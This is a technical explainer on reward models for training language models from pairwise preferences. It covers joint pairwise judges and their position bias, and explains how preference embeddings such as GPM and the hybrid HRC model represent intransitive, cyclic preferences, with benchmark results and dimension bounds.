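Training can also require a lot of computation, because a standard kernel method builds a matrix with one row and one column for each compared pair. If every pair among 1,000 items is compared, the matrix has 499,500 rows and about 250 billion entries. Most real datasets contain far fewer comparisons, and approximations can reduce the computation further. *Efficient Regularized Least-Squares Algorithms for Conditional Ranking on Relational Data* (2012) develops faster training methods for the least-squares version.

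### Language models that read both responses

A language model can learn its own pair features if it receives the prompt and both responses as one input. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built a small model of this kind in *LLM-Blender*, called PairRanker, which became known as PairRM. They scored the responses together because good responses often differ only slightly, and a model may detect the difference more easily when it can compare the texts directly. PairRanker gives each response a score and subtracts one from the other, as Bradley-Terry does, but a response's score can change with its opponent. For three responses A, B and C, the differences for A minus B, B minus C and C minus A therefore need not sum to zero, as they must under Bradley-Terry.

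Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned the comparison into a question with a one-letter answer. Their model reads the prompt, response A and response B, and they compute the preference from the probabilities it gives to the letters A and B:

$$\hat P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

They trained this model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same data. They also tested the original Llama model as a judge, with instructions but no extra training. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, in percent:

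| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Joint input | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |
| Instructions only | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |

The joint model gained most on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Comparing two solutions side by side may make an error easier to find. The benchmark checks separate pairs and does not test for cycles, so the gain does not show that the joint model captured preferences a scalar reward cannot represent. The last row is weak evidence about current judges, because developers now use much stronger language models and often ask for a written explanation before the verdict.

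*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives another argument for joint models. Bradley-Terry's best fit depends on which pairs people compare, as the 75% case showed. A sufficiently flexible joint model with unlimited data learns the true rate for every pair in the data, however often each one appears. In the 75% case, it would learn 70%, 70% and 75% even if people compared A with C ten times as often as either other pair. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the model will still be more accurate where it has more comparisons. If people never compare A with C, a joint model has to extrapolate their rate from similar pairs.

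In principle, a large enough joint model can represent any pattern of preferences, because its predictions for A and B and for B and C don't constrain its prediction for A and C. For the same reason, its errors can create cycles that the human judges do not have.

### Why the order of the responses matters

Munos and colleagues assume that a preference model is skew-symmetric, but a model that reads both responses in one input may not be. Zhang and colleagues trace this problem to how language models process text. The model encodes each word's position, so swapping the responses changes the input. In most current language models, each word can also draw only on earlier words, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the second when processing the first. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses during training, which reduces the bias but does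 not remove it.

Recent measurements show how large the effect can be:

- *AesRM* (2026), a study of video quality, measured how often a model's preference flips when two videos swap places. UniRM, an existing pairwise reward model, flipped on 29.9% of pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another.
- *WARP* (2026) counted a comparison as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The tie rate ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 71% for DeepSeek v3.2, although some of these may have been genuine ties.
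- *BayesJudge* (2026) examined verdicts on summaries that showed a position bias. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had 908 of them and chose the second summary in both orders 794 times, but the first in both orders only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first.

The judges in *WARP* tended to favour the first answer, while those in *BayesJudge* favoured the second. A developer therefore can't correct every judge with the same adjustment.

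Position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Suppose a model subtracts 0.5 from the score of whichever response comes first. If the unbiased log-odds for A over B are 0.3, A wins 45% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second, so the order changes which response the model favors. If the unbiased log-odds are 2, the two rates are 82% and 92%, and the model favors A in both orders.

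### Averaging over both orders

The standard remedy is to run the model twice and average. If $p(A,B)$ is the probability that the model gives to A when A comes first, the corrected probability is

$$\bar p(A,B) = \tfrac12\big(p(A,B) + 1 - p(B,A)\big).$$

The corrected probabilities for the two orders sum to one. In the example, the average of 45% and 69% is 57%, very close to the unbiased rate. Averaging the scores instead, as $\tfrac12(s(A,B) - s(B,A))$, recovers the log-odds of 0.3 exactly, because the constant bias cancels. The same subtraction, without the factor of one half, produced the pair features at the start of the section.

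Averaging makes the answers consistent, but it can't recover information that the bias has removed. If a judge always picks the second response with certainty, the average is 50% for every pair. Developers can also reduce the bias during training, for example by rewarding a judge for reaching the correct verdict in both orders.

### The cost of ranking many responses

A scalar reward model scores K responses in K calls. A joint model needs K(K−1)/2 calls, one for each pair, or K(K−1) if the developer averages over both orders. Each call also processes two responses instead of one.

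| Responses | Scalar reward | Joint model, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 |

Finding only the best of K responses can take just K−1 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that keeps the current winner and compares it with each remaining response in turn. But if A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, whichever response enters last wins. They got better results by comparing all the pairs and adding up each response's margins, so they made that the default.

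Dong, Xiong and colleagues used their Bradley-Terry model to rank several responses to each prompt for further training, even though the joint model was much better on reasoning. The Bradley-Terry model needed less computation, and it was easier to subtract a length penalty from its single reward. Much of the joint model's computation comes from processing a response again every time it is compared with a different one. Preference embeddings avoid this by computing one vector for each response and comparing the vectors.

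## How do preference embeddings represent cycles?

A preference embedding gives each response a vector and scores a pair of responses from the lengths of their vectors and the angle between them. If the vectors are spread around a circle, each response can beat the next one, and the last can beat the first. A language model still processes each response only once, as with a scalar reward.

### From two vectors to a score

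In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, so it is an arrow in a plane. To score A against B, rotate A's arrow 90 degrees anticlockwise and take the inner product with B's arrow. Rotation turns $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(-a_2, a_1)$, so the score is

$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the score, so the score is skew-symmetric. It is the same product feature as in the previous section's warmth and detail example, except that the model learns the coordinates during training instead of using two features the designer chose in advance.

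The same score in terms of lengths $\ell$ and angles $\theta$, measured anticlockwise, is

$$s(A,B) = \ell_A\, \ell_B \sin(\theta_B - \theta_A).$$

A therefore beats any response less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to any response less than half a turn clockwise from it.

Rock-paper-scissors needs three arrows of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart:

| Move | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
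| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

Rock's score against scissors is 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which the logistic function turns into a win rate of 70%. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same result, because each move lies 120 degrees anticlockwise from the one that beats it. The three scores around the cycle sum to 2.60, whereas with any scalar reward they would sum to zero. Rock always beats scissors in the real game, and multiplying all the scores by ten brings the model closer to this, with a win rate of 99.98%.

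Longer vectors work the same way. A vector with $2k$ coordinates is a set of $k$ arrows, each in its own plane. The model rotates each of A's arrows by 90 degrees and adds up the scores from all the planes. Zhang and colleagues prove that fixing this rotation in advance loses little generality, because any linear operation that is skew-symmetric and preserves the length of every vector is the same rotation, up to a change of axes.

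### Where Bradley-Terry fits in

Suppose the second coordinate is always 1 and the first is the reward. Then

$$s(A,B) = r_A \times 1 - 1 \times r_B = r_A - r_B,$$

which is Bradley-Terry. The three responses to the nervous speaker, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, become (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). All the arrows point into the upper half of the plane, so going clockwise ranks the responses from worst to best. A cycle in one plane needs arrows that surround the origin.

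The strength and consistency model that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess also uses one plane. A player with strength $u$ and consistency $v$ has the vector $(uv, v)$, so the score is $v_i v_j(u_i - u_j)$. The model could not represent a cycle because its consistencies were positive, which kept every vector in the upper half-plane. Allowing negative consistencies would let it represent cycles.

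In practice, designers often fix every vector at length 1, so that only the angles vary. One plane can then only approximate Bradley-Terry. Let $\alpha$ be the angle from A to B and $\beta$ the angle from B to C. The cycle sum, before any scaling, is

$$\sin\alpha + \sin\beta - \sin(\alpha+\beta) = 4 \sin\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\, \sin\tfrac{\beta}{2}\, \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

This is zero only if two of the three unit vectors point in the same direction. Three different unit vectors in one plane therefore never satisfy Bradley-Terry exactly, although they come close when the angles between them are small.

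The table shows the effect of increasing the angle. In every row, A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time. The scale multiplies all the scores to keep those two rates fixed.

| Angle from A to B and from B to C | Scale | A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 4.88 | 84.1% |
| 30° | 1.69 | 81.3% |
| 49.6° | 1.11 | 75% |
| 68.6° | 0.91 | 65% |
| 90° | 0.85 | 50% |
| 120° | 0.98 | 30% |

Small angles give nearly the 84.5% that Bradley-Terry requires. Unit vectors in a single plane can represent every row, including the running example that Bradley-Terry could not fit (third row), the case that no increasing link could fit (fourth row), and a cycle (last row).

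With a second plane, the embedding can again represent Bradley-Terry exactly, as long as the rewards stay within a fixed range. The first plane holds a scaled-down copy of the vector $(r, 1)$, where $r$ is the response's reward. In the second plane, every response's component points in the same direction and is just long enough to bring the whole vector to length 1. Components that point in the same direction score zero against each other, so the second plane doesn't change the score. Multiplying the score by a larger constant undoes the scaling in the first plane.

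### Enough planes for any pattern

Preference embeddings with enough planes can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of scores among a finite set of responses. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a construction that uses one plane for each response.

In B's plane, B has the vector (0, 1). Every other response has a second coordinate of 0 there, and a first coordinate equal to half its score against B. To check the score of A against B, we only need two planes:

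- In B's plane, A is $(\tfrac12 s(A,B),\, 0)$ and B is $(0, 1)$, which contributes $\tfrac12 s(A,B)$.
- In A's plane, A is $(0, 1)$ and B is $(\tfrac12 s(B,A),\, 0)$, which contributes $-\tfrac12 s(B,A)$. By skew-symmetry, this is also $\tfrac12 s(A,B)$.

In every other plane, both responses have a second coordinate of 0, so the contribution is zero. The total is $s(A,B)$, as required.

This construction uses six numbers per move for rock-paper-scissors, where two are enough. A second proof uses the standard linear algebra result that any skew-symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular planes, each with its own non-negative strength. For an even number $n$ of responses, $n/2$ planes are therefore enough. For an odd number, one direction is left over with a strength of zero, because the rank of a skew-symmetric matrix is always even. Any pattern among three responses therefore fits in a single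 plane if the vectors can vary in length. If they must have length 1, the theorem still holds with one extra plane, by the padding trick from the last section.

The theorem applies to a fixed list of responses whose scores we already know. It does not establish that a neural network can compute suitable vectors from the text of a new response, or how many comparisons the network would need to learn them. A developer must also choose the number of planes before seeing the responses, and the next section covers what goes wrong with too few.

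### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists used skew-symmetric scores long before language models existed. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the approach to a generalisation of expected utility theory that does not assume transitivity.

Chen and Joachims's 2016 blade-chest model gives each player two vectors, a blade for attack and a chest for vulnerability. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that a player has an advantage if their blade is close to the opponent's chest while their own chest is far from the opponent's blade. The model can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing rock's blade at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest, and paper's blade at rock's chest.

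Another version of the model uses inner products instead of distances:

$$s(A,B) = \text{blade}_A \cdot \text{chest}_B - \text{blade}_B \cdot \text{chest}_A.$$

If the blade holds the first coordinate from each plane and the chest holds the second, this score equals the preference embedding score. But the model was hard to fit. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) points out that its loss is not convex, so an optimiser can settle on a poor solution, and that researchers knew very little about how many dimensions to use.

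Balduzzi and colleagues added the same kind of term to chess ratings in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Their multidimensional Elo gives each player an ordinary Elo rating and a vector with $2k$ coordinates. The rating captures the part of the log-odds that adds up along a chain of players, and the vector approximates the remaining cyclic part. With $k = 0$, the system is ordinary Elo. In 2019 the same group studied the one-plane score as a game, called the disc game, in which each player chooses a point in a disc.

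A later version is easier to fit. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* estimates the whole table of log-odds at once. It limits the total strength of the planes rather than their number, so the fit can use a few strong planes or many weak ones. The resulting problem is convex, so an optimiser can find the best solution.

The paper also proves that the average squared error in the win probabilities shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{np}$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the number of players and $p$ is the share of pairs that have met. No method can improve on this rate in general. The rate is slower than under strong transitivity, but under weak or moderate transitivity alone, the worst-case error does not shrink towards zero. For prediction, assuming a few strong planes is therefore more useful than assuming only a consistent ranking, even though the planes allow cycles.

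In the model fitted to StarCraft II matches, more than 70% of all triples of players violated strong transitivity. A triple can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, and the figure comes from the model's fitted probabilities rather than directly from match results.

All of these models learn a separate vector for each player, so they can't score new responses. As with scalar rewards, a neural network has to compute the vector from the text.

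### The General Preference embedding Model

Zhang and colleagues built such a model, the General Preference embedding Model (GPM). It starts from a language model, like an ordinary reward model, and adds two small components.

The **embedding head** replaces the layer that produces the reward. It takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt and one response, and produces a vector with $2k$ coordinates. GPM then rescales the vector to length 1.

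The **scale gate** looks only at the prompt. It produces a non-negative number $\lambda_l(x)$ for each plane, which sets how much that plane counts for this prompt. The full score is

$$s(A,B \mid x) = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l(x)\,\big(a_{l1} b_{l2} - a_{l2} b_{l1}\big), \qquad P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s(A,B \mid x)}{0.1}\right).$$

Dividing the score by a temperature of 0.1 makes the predictions more extreme. Without this division, the predicted win rate for a plane with a strength of 1 could never exceed 73%. Unit vectors also keep the score between minus and plus the largest $\lambda_l$, and Zhang and colleagues use this bound to make training stable.

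With one plane, the gate can strengthen or weaken a preference but can't reverse it. With several planes, it can reverse a preference when A wins in one plane and B wins in another, because the prompt determines how much weight each plane gets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the planes may come to represent qualities such as helpfulness or style, but the training loss doesn't require this because it depends only on the total score.

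GPM's main practical advantage is that it needs less computation than a joint model. To compare 100 responses, GPM makes 100 calls to the language model and then combines the vectors in 4,950 pairs, which takes negligible arithmetic. A joint model would need up to 9,900 calls. GPM also has no position bias, because it encodes each response separately and swapping two responses changes only the sign of the score.

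However, GPM must summarise each response separately in a handful of numbers, so it can only use differences that those numbers capture. It can't process the two responses together, which may have helped the joint model on reasoning.

### Cycles built from ratings

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each response separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt that formed a cycle when each pair was judged on a different criterion. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. They made four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, each leaving out a different criterion. They trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, for 50 passes through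 the data.

| Criteria in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

No scalar reward could have done much better than these Bradley-Terry models. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the ranking A, B, C gets two of the three pairs right, and no ranking gets all three, so the maximum accuracy is 67%. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results are closer to 67% than to 50%, although Zhang and colleagues describe the results as close to random guessing.

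GPM's perfect scores measure accuracy on the training dataset, but on comparison pairs that were not used in training. They therefore show that a language model can learn vectors that reproduce cycles among responses from a small dataset, but not that GPM can recognise a cycle on an unfamiliar prompt.

Nor do these results show that people have cyclic preferences, because the researchers chose which criterion decided each pair. Zhang and colleagues offer two examples meant to show that cycles can arise without changing the criteria. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi:

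| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.50 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 |

In the proposed cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. But C has the highest average score and beats B on three of the four criteria, so B wins that comparison only if truthfulness decides it. The explanation for the cycle also describes some evaluators as preferring B to C and others as preferring C to A, which would be disagreement between people rather than a cycle in one person's judgments.

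### RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues also compared the two models on RewardBench after training them on about 80,000 comparisons from the public Skywork collection. They used Gemma-2B-it and Meta's larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Bradley-Terry and of the GPM with the highest average.

| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
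| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 67.32 | 63.37 | 85.68 | 83.04 | 74.85 |
| GPM, 2B, 6 coordinates | 79.61 | 75.66 | 85.27 | 88.61 | 82.29 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 88.55 | 85.75 | 91.49 | 96.47 | 90.56 |
| GPM, 8B, 8 coordinates | 93.58 | 87.50 | 91.08 | 95.44 | 91.90 |

GPM's average is 7.44 points higher with the small language model and 1.34 points higher with the large one. Most of the gain is in chat. Its safety score is slightly lower with both models, and its reasoning score is also slightly lower with the large one.

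### Why would GPM gain on a benchmark without cycles?

Because RewardBench consists of separate pairs, a scalar reward could get every one right by giving 1 to the correct response and 0 to the other. The ability to represent cycles therefore can't directly explain GPM's advantage.

Much of the gap with the small model seems to come from an unusually weak Bradley-Terry baseline. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both kinds of model again from the same two language models, on a version of the same Skywork data. (Their own model, which adds a scalar reward to GPM, comes up in the next section.) These are the average RewardBench scores from the two papers:

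| Model | 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 2B, Huang and colleagues | 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 8B, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 |
| GPM, 2 coordinates | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 |
| GPM, 4 coordinates | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 |

Five of the six results differ by less than one point between the papers. The sixth, for the small Bradley-Terry model, improves by almost five points. GPM's best advantage falls to 1.23 points with the small model and 0.68 with the large one.

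The temperature may be responsible. Huang and colleagues divided the score by 0.1 in every model, including Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues list that setting only for GPM and give the usual Bradley-Terry loss without it. Dividing by 0.1 gives a change in the rewards ten times the effect on the predicted log-odds, which could matter when training lasts only two passes with a small learning rate. This is a guess, since the two set-ups may differ in other ways.

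GPM's remaining advantage is small enough to depend on design details. Zhang and colleagues trained 16 versions of GPM from the large language model, with different numbers of coordinates and with or without the scale gate and unit length. Their average scores range from 90.18 to 91.90, and three are below the Bradley-Terry model's 90.56. Choosing the best version by its benchmark score also makes GPM look somewhat better than it would on new data.

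Huang and colleagues found no clear advantage for GPM over Bradley-Terry on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that mostly asks a model to pick the best of four responses. With the small language model, Bradley-Terry averaged 55.93, while GPM averaged 55.32 with two coordinates and 56.40 with four. With the large one, Bradley-Terry averaged 70.10, while GPM averaged 70.08 with two coordinates and 69.69 with four.

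If GPM does have a small real advantage, that advantage could have several causes that don't require cycles in the test. For example, the limit on the score might reduce overfitting, because training cannot keep pushing two responses further apart. The gate and the fixed length don't seem essential, since GPM with the small language model and two coordinates averaged 80.98 without either and 80.33 with both.

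Another possibility is that the training data contain patterns that no scalar reward can fit. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to them as closely as possible can put other pairs in the wrong order, as happened with Elo ratings in the three-player game. GPM could use its extra coordinates to fit these patterns and still rank the other pairs correctly. Testing this would require knowing how common such patterns are in the data.

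GPM may also be using its vectors mainly to rank responses. Suppose the vectors cluster around an average $m$, so that each is $m$ plus a deviation $u$. Writing $[p,q]$ for the score $p_1 q_2 - p_2 q_1$, the score of A against B becomes

$$s(A,B) = \underbrace{[u_A, m] - [u_B, m]}_{\text{difference between two rewards}} + \; [u_A, u_B].$$

The first part is an ordinary scalar reward, and only the second can produce a cycle. Huang and colleagues found that the average vector in a version of their model with two-dimensional embeddings was about (0.13, −0.51), well away from zero. Although that model has a separate scalar reward, its vectors still seem to encode some of the ranking. GPM has no separate reward, so its vectors have to encode all of it.

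## How many dimensions do cyclic preferences need?

Two dimensions are enough to represent a three-way cycle, as long as the model only has to predict the winner of each pair. Adding a fourth response that beats all three requires four dimensions in total, and some larger patterns require many more. Matching the exact probabilities can require as many dimensions as there are responses.

A developer has to choose the number of dimensions before training. In theory, about $n$ dimensions are always enough for $n$ responses, but the GPM versions in the previous section's tables used eight or fewer, so it matters which preference patterns a model with few dimensions cannot represent.

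### Predicting only the winners

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021), in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, study this question for tournaments. For every pair of items in a set, a tournament records which item wins more often, but not by how much. It fits in $d$ dimensions if some preference embedding with $d$ coordinates gives the winner of every pair a positive score against the loser.

These results also apply to GPM, which rescales every vector to length 1. Rescaling a response's vector multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, so the winner of every pair stays the same. Benchmarks such as RewardBench also count only winners.

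### What fits in one plane

With two dimensions, which make one plane, each response is an arrow that beats everything less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

The three-way cycle then looks like a clock face with A at 12, B at 8 and C at 4.

A fourth response, D, would beat A, B and C only if all three lay in the half of the clock face that runs anticlockwise from D. If D is at 1, that half contains A and B but not C, so D loses to C.

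No arrangement of the arrows lets D beat all three responses in a cycle. The three would all have to lie in the half of the clock face that runs counterclockwise from D. But when three responses lie in the same half, the one furthest clockwise beats the other two, and in a three-way cycle no response beats both of the others. D can't lose to all three either, because they would then all have to lie in the half that runs clockwise from D.

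Rajkumar and colleagues prove that two dimensions represent exactly the locally transitive tournaments, in which the items that any given item beats form a consistent ranking among themselves, and so do the items that beat it. Bandekar, Csikvári and colleagues (2024) note in *Extremal Number of Arborescences* that a tournament is locally transitive exactly when it has no three-way cycle with a fourth item that beats all three or loses to all three. Such a pattern is therefore the only obstacle to representing a tournament in two dimensions.

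Four responses have 64 possible tournaments, and 48 of them can be represented in two dimensions. Half of the 48 are plain rankings, and the other half contain a four-way cycle. The remaining 16 have a three-way cycle and a fourth response that either beats all three or loses to all three.

The proof that every locally transitive tournament fits in a plane relies on reversing the arrows that represent responses. Reversing one response's arrow turns its wins into losses and its losses into wins, and leaves all other results the same. For example, suppose A ranks above B and B ranks above C. If we reverse B, then B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, which is a cycle. Rajkumar and colleagues show that we can turn any locally transitive tournament into a ranking by picking one item and reversing the arrow of every item it beats. A ranking fits in a plane, so we can draw the ranking there and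 reverse the same arrows again to recover the original tournament.

One plane also makes it easier to choose a ranking when the preferences contain cycles. In general, no known efficient method always finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest results. In a plane, at least one of the best rankings lists the responses in order around the circle, so 100 responses give only 100 rankings to check, one for each starting point.

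Rajkumar and colleagues also examined 114 real tournaments of 5 to 23 items, built from data such as election ballots and preferences among types of sushi or cars. Two thirds of the tournaments (76) were locally transitive. This count includes plain rankings, so it doesn't measure how common cycles are. For the remaining tournaments with up to nine items, they calculated that four or six dimensions are enough.

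### Patterns that need more planes

With a second plane, the model can represent D beating A, B and C while preserving their cycle. In the first plane, A, B and C keep their cyclic arrangement and D has the vector (0, 0). In the second plane, A, B and C all have the vector (1, 0) and D has the vector (0, −1). The second plane adds nothing to the scores among A, B and C because their vectors there are identical. D's score against each of them is $0 \times 0 - (-1) \times 1 = 1$, so D beats all three.

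The same method can add a dominant response, one that beats all the others, to any set of responses. This requires at most one extra plane, however complicated the cycles among the other responses are.

Other patterns need more dimensions for the same number of items. Rajkumar and colleagues build such patterns from doubly regular tournaments, in which every item beats the same number of others and every pair of items has the same number of defeated opponents in common. The three-way cycle is the smallest example. With 11 items, each item beats five others, and any two items have two defeated opponents in common. Each pattern in the table consists of a doubly regular tournament plus one item that beats all the rest.

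| Dimensions | Pattern that does not fit | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Three-way cycle plus a dominant item | 4 |
| 4 | Doubly regular tournament of 11 plus a dominant item | 12 |
| $2(d-1)$ | Doubly regular tournament of $12d^2-1$ plus a dominant item, if one exists | $12d^2$ |

The general result is much weaker than the special one. For four dimensions, the last row gives a pattern of 108 items that doesn't fit, while the row above gives one of 12. Rajkumar and colleagues believe that some pattern of eight items doesn't fit either, but could not prove it. Reversing every arrow to and from an item in any of these patterns produces another that doesn't fit, because the reversal only flips the sign of that item's vector and leaves the number of coordinates the same.

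Rajkumar and colleagues also prove that representing every tournament on $n$ items takes at least $\sqrt{n}$ dimensions, so some tournament on 100 responses needs at least ten. The proof uses a table of plus and minus signs to represent the tournament. If the wins are spread very evenly, no small number of directions accounts for much of the table, so a few dimensions can't reproduce all its signs. They conjecture that $2d$ dimensions can never represent a doubly regular tournament of $4d-1$ items plus a dominant item. If they are right, and tournaments of the required sizes exist, the worst case takes more than $n/2$ dimensions.

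Most tournaments with only a few surprising results need far fewer. To get an upper bound, put the responses in some order and count those that beat at least one response ranked above them. If there are $m$ of them, then

$$\text{dimensions needed} \le 2(m+1).$$

One plane represents the ranking, and each of the $m$ responses that beat a higher-ranked one gets another plane to correct those results. In that extra plane, the response has one arrow, the higher-ranked responses it beats share a perpendicular arrow, and all other responses are zero. With suitable arrow lengths, the correction reverses the ranking for those pairs only. A response that beats three higher-ranked ones therefore needs only one extra plane. In the example of D above the cycle, the order D, A, B, C has only one such response, C, which beats A, so the bound is four dimensions, exactly the number needed.

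Reversing arrows before counting can lower $m$. Finding the best reversals and the best order takes a lot of computation, so Rajkumar and colleagues calculated the bound only for their smaller tournaments.

### Why exact probabilities need more dimensions

Suppose people rank ten responses consistently, and the higher-ranked response in every pair wins 70% of the time. Two dimensions are enough to predict which response usually wins each pair, but reproducing the 70% win rate exactly takes ten.

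This follows from the table of log-odds, which has one row and one column for each response. Every entry off the diagonal is 0.85 or −0.85. The number of dimensions an exact embedding needs is the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. Bandekar and colleagues show that if we scale these entries to 1 and −1 and the number of responses is even, the determinant is odd. It therefore can't be zero, so the table has full rank. The argument doesn't depend on which response is favoured in each pair, so it covers every tournament on an even number of responses in which all favourites have the same win rate.

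Representing a long cycle exactly can take many more dimensions than predicting who wins each match in it. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a cycle in which each player beats the next by the same score and ties with everyone else. With 11 players, an exact embedding takes ten dimensions. Two dimensions are enough to make each player beat the next, if we place the players evenly around a circle. But the ties are lost. If we scale the scores so that each player beats the next 70% of the time, the model predicts that a player beats the one three places along about 82% of the time, although those two should tie.

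The number of free parameters shows how quickly extra planes add flexibility. For $n$ responses, an embedding with $k$ planes has $k(2n-2k-1)$ free parameters, not counting changes to the vectors that leave every score the same. With ten responses, the embedding has 45 probabilities to match.

| Model | Free parameters for ten responses |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 9 |
| One plane | 17 |
| Two planes | 30 |
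| Three planes | 39 |
| Four planes | 44 |
| Five planes | 45 |

A model with too few planes may still approximate the true probabilities well. How well depends on how much of the table the strongest planes account for, which developers have to measure on their own data.

### Splitting the scores into a ranking and a remainder

Any skew-symmetric table of scores is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. In the ranking part, each score is a difference between two rewards, so this part always fits in a single plane. In the cyclic part, each response's scores against all the others sum to zero. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied this split to ranking data in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, and Balduzzi and colleagues extended it to games with infinitely many possible players. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) applies it to tables of results between competitors.

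If we have scores for all pairs among $n$ responses, each response's reward is its average score, counting a score of zero against itself:

$$r_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{B} s(A,B), \qquad s(A,B) = (r_A - r_B) + c(A,B).$$

Suppose A beats B with log-odds 1.6 (an 83% win rate), B beats C with log-odds 1.3 (79%), and C beats A with log-odds 0.1 (52%). The rewards are $(1.6-0.1)/3 = 0.5$ for A, $(-1.6+1.3)/3 = -0.1$ for B and $(-1.3+0.1)/3 = -0.4$ for C.

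| Pair | Score | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| B against C | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C against A | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1.0 |

The ranking part puts A first and C last, even though C narrowly beats A. With three responses, the cyclic part for each pair around the cycle is always a third of the cycle sum.

The squares of the two parts also add up. The squared scores sum to 4.26, with 1.26 from the ranking part and 3.00 from the cyclic part, so about 70% of the total is cyclic. Jiang, Lim and colleagues use the size of the cyclic part to judge whether to trust a ranking. They show that the ranking part is the least-squares fit, which also gives a way to compute it when some pairs have no comparisons.

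When people haven't compared every pair of responses, the cyclic part can contain both cycles within triangles of responses and cycles that appear only in longer loops. For example, if people compare six responses only with their neighbours in a ring, there are no complete triangles, but the preferences can still form a cycle around the ring. If most of the inconsistency is in triangles, Jiang, Lim and colleagues suggest that the ranking may be reliable for responses ranked far apart and unreliable for those ranked close together.

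The split also depends on which responses are in the set. Suppose we add two copies of C to the example, so that C appears three times. B beats C easily, so B's reward rises to 0.46, while A's falls to 0.26. B now ranks above A, although no pair's score has changed. The ranking part therefore describes how well each response does against a particular set of opponents.

### The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model

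Huang and colleagues build this split into a language-model reward model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary scalar reward to GPM's embedding score:

$$s(A,B) = (r_A - r_B) + v_A^\top W v_B.$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are unit vectors, and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix that contains the rotation. One language model produces both the reward and the vector, so HRC processes each response only once, like GPM. HRC also keeps GPM's gate, which adjusts the cyclic part for each prompt, and it limits the reward to a fixed range.

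Multidimensional Elo, described in the previous section, has the same form, but Huang and colleagues compute both parts from text and train them together. They motivate the design with Stratego, a board game in which the higher-ranked piece usually wins. The marshal beats the miner, but the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal, so the game has both a hierarchy and a cycle.

Their main theoretical argument concerns dominant responses, which beat every response in a cycle. The first half of their theorem is that GPM needs more than one plane to represent a cycle plus a dominant response, which agrees with Rajkumar and colleagues' result. In the second half, they claim that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle that GPM cannot represent together with a dominant response. HRC, by contrast, can give the dominant response a very high reward.

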